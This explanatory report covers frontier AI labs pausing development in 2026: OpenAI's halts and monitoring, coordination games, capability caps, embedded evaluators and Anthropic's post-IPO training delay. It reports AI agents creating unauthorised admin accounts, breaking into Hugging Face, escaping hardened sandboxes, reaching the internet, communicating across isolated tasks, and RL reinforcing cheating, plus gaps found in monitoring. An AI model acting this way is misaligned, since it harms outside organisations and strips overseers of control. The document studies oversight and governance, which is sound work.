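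For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, the responders would probably have had to stop the test on 27 June, provided that the system had classed the alert as one of the most serious. They had traced it to real activity by the agents, so they could hardly have called it a false alarm.

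OpenAI also aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors finding the activity. Together, the two limits allow agents up to an hour before anyone stops them. That is much shorter than the 11 days that passed in July between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to them, but an AI agent can do a lot in an hour. On 26 June, agents created two administrator accounts of their own within 22 minutes of gaining administrator access to an internal service. OpenAI said in August that it was working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answered the alert, and that it eventually wanted fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases.

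According to OpenAI, the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make the monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, so a different kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test.

False alarms may create pressure to loosen the controls. IT Brief New Zealand describes a smaller stop, in which OpenAI paused internal access to a model when problems emerged and restored limited access after testing its fixes. The controls were deliberately cautious at first, and OpenAI later adjusted them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Like the falling number of cord pulls at NUMMI, a drop in interruptions is ambiguous, because the monitor may have become more accurate or merely less sensitive.

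### Whether OpenAI kept its promise on Astra

On 7 August, while staff were still tightening security, OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to qualify. Without human help, it could find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and develop working attacks on them. Or it could devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

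On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from the previous few days' results that it could not rule out Critical capability. It did not wait for certainty, and its standard was close to the one the FAA used to ground the DC-10.

But OpenAI stopped less than the FAA did. Although its framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, it paused only the internal Astra work that didn't yet meet its new security requirements. It said these steps would let development continue safely.

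OpenAI can defend this on the wording, because it had concluded only that Astra might be Critical and had arguably specified safeguards by writing the new requirements. In practice, it went further by requiring paused work to meet those requirements before restarting. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused.

The distinction between "might be" and "is" is somewhat suspect, however, because tests of dangerous capabilities rarely give a definite answer, and a halt that depends on one might never happen. Readers of the framework in 2025 would probably have expected work on Astra to stop, and Forlini describes the framework as a commitment to pause development at that threshold. OpenAI probably kept its promise as literally worded. But it never reported a complete halt to Astra's development, so the events of August didn't show whether it would stop all work on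 its most valuable model.

OpenAI stressed at the time that Astra had not been involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. It later disclosed in its technical report that on 19 July a research model from the same family as Astra had regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems, using material that other agents had left behind. The later stages of that model's training differed from Astra's, so its behaviour is only weak evidence of what Astra would do, but it was still a good reason to put Astra behind stronger barriers.

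### The September pause

In September, weeks after OpenAI had described its new safeguards, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of them on 1 October, and announced this on 23 October.

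| | Summer halt | September halt |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The break-in at Hugging Face, and later the Astra results | A research model's access to the internet |
| What stopped | Risky internal use of advanced models, and RL on the latest models due for release | Training and testing of the most capable models |
| How long it lasted | Two weeks for most of the RL, and longer for the largest run and some other work | Until 1 October, when RL and internal use resumed |
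| What allowed a restart | New controls for each workload, but no published standard for ending the two-week pause | Additional security safeguards |
| When OpenAI described it | 18 August, with some work still on hold | 23 October, 22 days after the restart |

While training was stopped, OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying on 28 September that this version "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The company had already identified persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as one cause of the July break-in, so its researchers appear to have applied the lesson. But delaying the release was not a stand-down, and it did not protect OpenAI's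 own systems from the model.

On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a tougher condition for restarting training. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, these would amount to a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence about the risks, like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still working on a framework for it when RL resumed three days later. If it eventually publishes such documents, outsiders will have more to check than the company's word that it was ready.

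The most durable change was to take training offline. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training. This prevents models from misusing a connection, but keeping them offline still depends on correct settings, and a wrong setting had caused the September incident.

OpenAI therefore needs a backup safeguard. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI described one in November that stops work automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt the output of models in research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. The 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order, so this limit wouldn't have helped on 27 June, when on-call staff saw no need to give one.

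### What the second incident shows

The September incident suggests that the summer halt was less effective than it should have been. OpenAI had spent weeks closing off routes to the internet, and that work should have found an ordinary fault like a configuration error.

OpenAI's response was much better in September than in July, though. In July the agents had been online for 12 days, and Hugging Face had already announced a break-in, before OpenAI realised that its own models were probably responsible. In September the model had access only briefly, and OpenAI treated the access alone as enough reason to stop training. The comparison is rough because the models and the faults were different, and one successful response doesn't show how often the monitoring would work.

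The hazards OpenAI has found since then are probably more informative. It had its strongest models attack its new containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models escaped from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that confine a program), found new paths to the internet, and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Finding these weaknesses in a deliberate test is much better than learning about them from another company, but it suggests that there may be more.

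OpenAI has also been reviewing its agents' past activity. It has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*, a Chinese news brief. Much of that activity may have come before the summer halt, so the number doesn't show whether the halt worked, but it suggests that the problem was much wider than one break-in.

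In October, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), a review for METR, reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July. Reuters reported that OpenAI said in response that it had patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using, but that METR had not checked this (*AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, 2026). The review didn't cover the changes OpenAI made during the summer, so it doesn't show whether the pauses made the company safer.

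## Rivals and attempts to slow down together, 2026

Anthropic's summer halt probably overlapped with OpenAI's, but only because both companies were dealing with similar incidents. Each had to decide whether it could risk pausing when others might not. By the end of the year, the leaders of both companies were proposing ways to slow down together.

### When it pays to stop alone

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the general problem with a mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how much care to take. More care slows a team down but makes a disaster less likely if that team wins. The danger can grow as more teams join or as teams become more hostile to one another. More surprisingly, it also grows when teams know more about one another's progress, because knowing that the race is close gives them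 a reason to take less care.

A simpler game between two labs, with invented scores, shows when a lab should stop alone. Higher scores are better.

| What the labs do | Long pause | Short pause, when an accident mostly hurts the lab that causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 5 each | 5 each |
| Only one pauses | −2 for that lab, 8 for its rival | 3 each |
| Both continue | 1 each | 1 each |

With the long pause, a lab scores 8 by continuing and 5 by pausing if its rival pauses. If its rival continues, it scores 1 by continuing and −2 by pausing. Continuing is better either way, so both labs continue and get 1 each, although they would get 5 each if both paused. With the short pause, a lab scores 3 by continuing and 5 by pausing if its rival pauses. If its rival continues, it scores 1 by continuing and 3 by pausing, so it should pause whatever it expects its rival to do.

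The halts of 2026 look much more like the short pause. Most of the stopped work restarted within weeks, and customers could still use existing products. The July break-in hurt Hugging Face, but OpenAI also lost research time and suffered damage to its own systems, so it had a selfish reason to make repairs. Its willingness to stop for two weeks is therefore poor evidence that it would stop alone for a year.

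The two cases differ in how much a lone pause transfers to the rival. If the transfer is *x* points, the lab that pauses gets 3 − *x* and its rival gets 3 + *x*. Pausing is the better choice as long as *x* is below 2, and in the long pause *x* is 5. If each week of pausing transfers half a point, the limit for a lone pause is four weeks. If AI doubles the speed of research, so that each week transfers a whole point, the limit is two weeks.

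The type of danger can also affect a lab's decision to stop alone. If a rival's accident could start a pandemic or disable the internet, a lab that stopped alone would lose its lead and still suffer from the accident. Labs may therefore find it hardest to stop alone over the hazards that matter most to everyone else.

### From a staff letter to a White House accord

Anthropic had argued in its Responsible Scaling Policy that if a careful lab paused alone, the least careful labs would set the pace. In a post quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, OpenAI's Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a way to take "coordinated action, including slowing frontier development when needed".

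On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. The letter warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to control. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down.

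The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI, so the letter's description of "intense competitive pressure" came partly from people who could stop a training run themselves. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge is useful for starting negotiations, but it doesn't change the scores in the long-pause game, where each lab still does better by continuing even if both know they would prefer to slow down together.

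On 3 September Altman told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He expected that labs would have to slow their releases so their controls could catch up, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026).

Nine days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed slowing development itself. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was the break-in at Hugging Face, which had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

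Amodei thought the pause that researchers called for in 2023 would have achieved little, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of the day weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying them for such dangers was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. By 2026 researchers had misbehaving models to study, and he thought one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. A stand-down is worth more when people know what they are looking for, as Microsoft's engineers did when they searched for buffer overruns in 2002.

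Under Amodei's three-part plan, every frontier lab would admit embedded evaluators, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The rest of the plan depended on other companies or governments.

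According to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed with the essay within hours. Agreeing committed them to very little, but Altman also promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge on evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI then joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Working with them helps outsiders see what a lab is doing, but doesn't by itself slow any lab down.

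### How to measure a limit

On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that a common limit could be based on perplexity. This measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text, before any reinforcement learning. Researchers usually quote its logarithm, called loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

OpenAI now measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and the later models about 47%. (The probability is *e* to the power of minus the loss, and "typically" here means a geometric average.)

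Suppose several labs each promised not to train a model that scored below 0.70 until people could monitor models' behaviour to an agreed standard. Once they met that standard, the labs would set a lower limit with a new condition. This has the structure of a good stand-down rule, because a measurement starts the stop and a particular safeguard ends it.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, while calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They proposed that the limits loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. A lab can therefore support the proposal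 without changing what it does.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He considered loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes a model capable, labs could game it, and such a limit would encourage them to put more effort into RL.

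OpenAI's models illustrate the first of these problems. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5 on a capability index that Kaplan cites. OpenAI had improved o1 after pretraining, so a limit based on loss would have applied equally to both.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress such a limit would miss. Among models whose parameters anyone can download, capabilities at a given perplexity rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading labs, improvements that now take a year would take about 23 months under a cap. Ivanov calls this the largest slowdown a cap could achieve and doubts that the result would apply to those labs, since labs that couldn't improve pretraining would try harder at everything else.

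A cap on pretraining would leave RL running and make it more attractive, which Kaplan thinks "may be a more dangerous path". This warning is also hard to dismiss, because RL had reinforced cheating in one of OpenAI's training runs.

The labs' figures aren't comparable either, because each company tests its models on its own private code. A lab with unusually predictable code would reach the limit sooner than a rival with an equally good model, and a lab that wanted to reach it later could pick a harder test. A neutral body could give every lab's models the same secret test, but the labs would have to trust it with access to their unreleased models.

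Publishing the figures carries some risk. Pachocki acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and *Racing to the Precipice* argues that such knowledge makes a race more dangerous. Labs need to know enough about one another to trust a joint limit, but they could use the same information to work out how little progress they would need to take the lead.

### Why the labs can't simply agree

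American antitrust law is an obstacle to the most obvious solution, an agreement between developers to slow down. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are particularly hostile to agreements to restrict output. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to train no better models for six months, their customers would have to wait for a better product and neither company would need to fear losing them to the other, which is also what companies in an ordinary cartel want.

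A safety motive may not protect an agreement among rivals to slow down from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence, holding that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

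A lab can still pause by itself, as both did in 2026. Pachocki suggests that each lab adopt the common limits individually, which may be legally safer than a contract. But a court can infer an agreement from companies' conduct, so executives who discuss the limits beforehand take a risk. Amodei wrote only that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

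Congress could pass an exemption, or a regulator could set the limit itself, much as the FAA grounded every American DC-10 at once. Unlike an exemption, a regulator's order would bind even labs that did not want to slow down.

### How a lab could check on its rival

Even a lawful agreement would fail if labs could break it secretly. Suppose two labs promise a long pause and one of them continues working. That lab scores 8 if its rival doesn't find out, but each lab scores 1 if the rival finds out early and resumes work too. Keeping the promise scores 5. If the probability of discovery is *p*, cheating scores 8 − 7*p* on average, which is more than 5 when *p* is below three in seven, or about 43%.

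Outsiders who test only finished models are unlikely to detect incidents like the July break-in, which happened long before any release, because they can't see what a lab is training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses that incident to argue for access equivalent to an employee's. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and no test of the model can show that.

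Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving such access to METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Six METR staff work with Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

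Altman had promised "employee level" access too, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the resulting pilot much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce has set out its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, so they can be compared directly with Altman's promise.

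| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | A few models, selected tests and past records, with OpenAI deciding on requests for more |
| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks from early December |
| What the evaluator can publish | Its own conclusions, without a veto | Its own report, but no results on models OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the company can remove | Non-public information | It can request the removal of non-public information |
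| What the evaluator can disclose about limits | That the company made redactions, and whether they mattered | What access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction. The prototype that broke into Hugging Face was an internal model, so if Transluce found another like it, it couldn't tell the public. It could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report. That committee may be able to act on a warning, but a rival deciding whether to keep its side of an agreement wouldn't hear about it.

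Apollo Research has more time, with six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own controls during training, testing and internal use (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). It too can explain publicly how its access was limited. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but concluded that the pilot didn't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord, a weaker promise that it plausibly meets.

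METR's first months at Anthropic suggest that even generous access leaves the public with little to examine. In November METR published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which anyone enforcing a speed limit would need to know. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster.

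That is a fair reason, and a pacing agreement might not require the evidence. If labs trust the same evaluator, its statement that a lab has kept its promise may be enough. METR already has people at both Anthropic and OpenAI, although only Anthropic has given them access like an employee's.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the officials whom bank regulators station inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, while METR can't. An agreement between labs could still have some force without fines, because a lab that METR caught breaking it would lose the benefit of its rivals' restraint. But the objection is right about protecting the public, because the rivals would punish the lab by resuming the race, which is a poor outcome for everyone else.

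### How much slowing would be enough

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's proposal, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI offers great benefits, and companies can build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that companies couldn't build it safely.

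Amodei instead outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at every frontier lab. It would let the government block a release, or even internal training, that posed an unacceptable risk. He also proposed a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a lab couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version on its own and delayed a pretraining run by six weeks.

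Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports most of these measures but wants labs to pause AI research as soon as possible. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence would take many years of slower progress. The United States could slow down alone only for as long as its lead over China lasted, and Lifland thinks that lead is far too short. An early pause would show China that America was serious and buy time to negotiate. If the talks failed, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

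In the group's model, a waiting period that started in January 2027 and covered every improvement to an AI model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The first figure makes sense because researchers would always be working with AI tools two or three months older than the best available, so they would reach the same point roughly that much later. The estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that 60 to 90 days would not be enough if the safety work needs years.

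The disagreement between Amodei and Lifland therefore depends largely on how hard the safety problem is. If one or two more years of research would make the risk small, as Amodei hopes, a domestic slowdown might cover much of the time needed. If the research takes ten years, no lead over China will last that long, and a deal becomes necessary even if it looks unlikely.

The main objection to Lifland's plan also concerns China. A Chinese developer that didn't join an American pause would be like the rival that scores 8. Lifland expects a pause to signal good faith, but the Chinese government could just as well treat it as a chance to catch up, and there has been no earlier pause of this kind to judge by. His fallback of resuming slowly would limit the loss but not remove it.

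In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks Anthropic's offers are far too small. If there are six more generations of Claude before the company can no longer control its models, a 14-day wait for each would add 84 days, even generously assuming that nothing else progressed in the meantime. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop the car because going a little slower isn't much use.

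He also rejects Anthropic's reluctance to adopt longer waits unless its competitors do. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that. This changes the scores in the game, because if everybody dies when both labs continue, a lab has no lead worth protecting, and even a lone pause that buys only a few months is better than none.

Critics of a lone pause can question whether it would gain any time, since a rival might reach the same point on almost the same date. Supporters call their position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Raising awareness is essential to the position, because a halt at a leading lab might persuade governments and competitors to act when another essay wouldn't. Scott Alexander argued against the idea in *Against SURA*, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin wrote replies defending it.

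Anthropic's own history provides some evidence for the supporters' view. Amodei's strategy assumes that rivals copy good practices, and he tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic. OpenAI copied the promise of embedded evaluators almost immediately, though it has so far delivered a weaker version. This suggests that a lab can lead by example on measures that require little sacrifice, but it is much weaker evidence that rivals would follow a lab that went a year without training.

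Another group of critics distrusts the slowdown's proponents. Trent writes that pacing "functions like a moat", and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* had already complained that Amodei's warnings would conveniently crush his competition. Karpf (2026) adds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A limit that holds every lab near its present position does suit the leader, and large companies can follow strict rules more easily than small ones.

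That is a good reason to keep the labs from writing the rules, though it doesn't show that they are wrong about the danger. Karpf agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial competition can make serious harm more likely. But he argues that the industry can't restrain itself, because its leaders' moral concerns and financial interests will conflict. He suggested judging Amodei by what Amodei was willing to postpone. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, and in September Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

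## Investors and Anthropic's six-week training delay, autumn 2026

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. People who had just bought shares in a very fast-growing company learned that it would deliberately slow down, and they could sell within minutes if they objected.

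### How investors can press a lab

Investors can punish a pause without a vote by selling their shares. This lowers the share price, so the company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount of money. Employees who hold shares become poorer, and some may leave for a rival that is still training.

Anthropic doesn't need new money soon. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates from the stock filing that the company had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion of it. Its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for those six months, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*).

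The bills Anthropic has already agreed to pay are a bigger constraint. By November it had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the 12 months from October 2026. That leaves about $381 billion for the 39 months from October 2027, or $117 billion a year.

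Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. If revenue stayed at that level, the company would eventually owe about $49 billion a year more than it took in, before paying any staff. Its savings could cover that gap for a few years. But *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the company telling investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

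Revenue might also fall during a long pause. Kahn reports that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many customers can cut their use or cancel with little or no notice. If they left for a rival, Anthropic's computing bills would stay the same. Amodei has said the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay those bills if demand is weak.

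*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that some of the companies that collect these payments are also Anthropic's shareholders and lenders. Most holders of Anthropic's non-voting shares are business partners of this kind. They can't vote for a restart, but Anthropic depends on them for the machines it trains on, so it has reason to care what they think.

Employees can press a lab to slow down as well as to keep going, and a lab that never slows down can lose some of them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in the months before the listing, and that a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day the shares began trading.

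### What an idle day costs

Anthropic hasn't published the cost of leaving a training cluster idle, but its filings can be used to set rough limits on it. Each row below is a published total divided by the number of days it covers.

| What the total covers | Total | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| All computing and infrastructure, January to June 2026 | $8.945 billion | $49 million |
| Computing rented on short-term terms, July to September 2026 | $5.0 billion | $54 million |
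| Purchase and lease payments due in the year from October 2026 | $70.7 billion | $194 million |

The first total comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing alone over the same six months. That figure is hard to reconcile with the first total, but it implies a similar daily cost, $54 million.

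The figure of $194 million a day is close to a ceiling, because it assumes that every computer Anthropic pays for sits idle. Many of them are serving customers, who could keep using Claude throughout the delay. If the postponed run had reserved a quarter of the capacity, a share chosen only for illustration, leaving that quarter idle for six weeks would cost 42 × $194 million ÷ 4, or about $2 billion.

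Even that is probably too high, because Anthropic was short of computing capacity. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, mainly because of a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations and $5.0 billion of short-term computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Short-term computing costs significantly more than capacity booked years ahead. If the delay freed some chips, the company could use them to serve customers or rent fewer at the higher price. Anthropic says it earns more than two dollars of revenue for each dollar it spends on computing, so putting off a training run might improve its finances for a few weeks.

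In a longer pause, Anthropic would have more trouble finding other uses for the chips. It owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined $276.2 billion or more, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Payment is due only as the suppliers deliver, but they deliver on their own schedule, so new machines would keep arriving during a pause.

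### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where directors who weigh these interests carefully and have no personal conflict have strong protection against lawsuits. A shareholder who lost money because of a six-week delay would therefore have a weak case. But the duty to balance these interests doesn't require a pause either. Only shareholders can sue to enforce it, so a member of the public who thought Anthropic was moving too fast could not.

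The company also warned investors about its own technology at unusual length. The risk section of its filing ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic warned that its models were getting better at concealing their objectives, which might reduce its ability to measure their alignment (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Such warnings make it harder for shareholders to claim later that they weren't told safety could be expensive.

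Mowshowitz read the same filing as a retreat. In his summary, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators but would otherwise pace development only as part of an industry-wide effort. It also called using AI to build better AI its core plan, and claimed it would lose to its rivals if this failed. He thought the company was downplaying its willingness to "pay real costs for safety".

On 2 November, Anthropic also warned that it might "imminently" meet its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of dramatically faster progress attributable to AI, roughly a doubling of the usual pace. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Anyone who bought shares on 19 November could have known that the company was close to one of its safety thresholds, although the policy requires a delay only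 in certain circumstances that depend on Anthropic's rivals.

### Who can order a pause, and who can block one

Anthropic's shareholders have very little control over the company. A company owned by the seven founders holds one special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of the directors.

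OpenAI's arrangement dates from October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the company to restructure, with conditions. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business through its right to appoint directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviews how the business develops and releases its models.

| Who | What they can do | What limits them |
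|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive | Order a pause or end one | The board can overrule or dismiss him |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove most of Anthropic's directors | It has to act through those directors, and the founders and employees together can overrule it |
| Anthropic's founders | Outvote all other shareholders on most matters | They don't elect the trust's directors |
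| Anthropic's public shareholders | Sell their shares, or sue the directors | The founders can outvote them |
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI's business | It has to act through those directors |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Require safety measures, up to halting a release | Its explicit power to halt covers releases, not training |

OpenAI's conditions are stricter than Anthropic's in one respect. OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission when they decide a question of safety or security, while Anthropic's directors must weigh their company's mission against shareholders' returns. But the committee's clearest power would have been little use in July, when the danger came from an internal prototype, so the committee would have had to argue that a halt to training was one of the safety measures it could require.

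None of these overseers has publicly forced either company to stop. The nearest case is from November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board did not order a halt to training. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, and Altman returned within days. The board had the legal right to dismiss him but couldn't run the company without its employees, many of whom had been hoping to sell shares.

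Employees may matter at Anthropic for the same reason, and they also have a formal role there because the founders need their support to overrule the trust. Many employees would lose money if a long pause lowered the share price. They might still back a pause, since plenty of them joined because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. But the trust could find it hard to impose a pause that both the founders and the employees opposed.

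Public shareholders have the weakest formal position, so they can't make Anthropic restart training. The arrangement protects a pause that the founders want, but gives much less help to anyone seeking one without their support.

### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. Anthropic kept selling its current models and continued smaller-scale research.

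Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and called it a way to hold the company to "a higher standard of safety". The company also had its reputation to consider, because a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had recently declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

This was probably the cheapest time to stop. Anthropic hadn't begun the run, so it had no half-trained model to set aside and could use the chips for other work. Microsoft had a similar advantage in 2002, when it began its security push after finishing most of the new Windows features.

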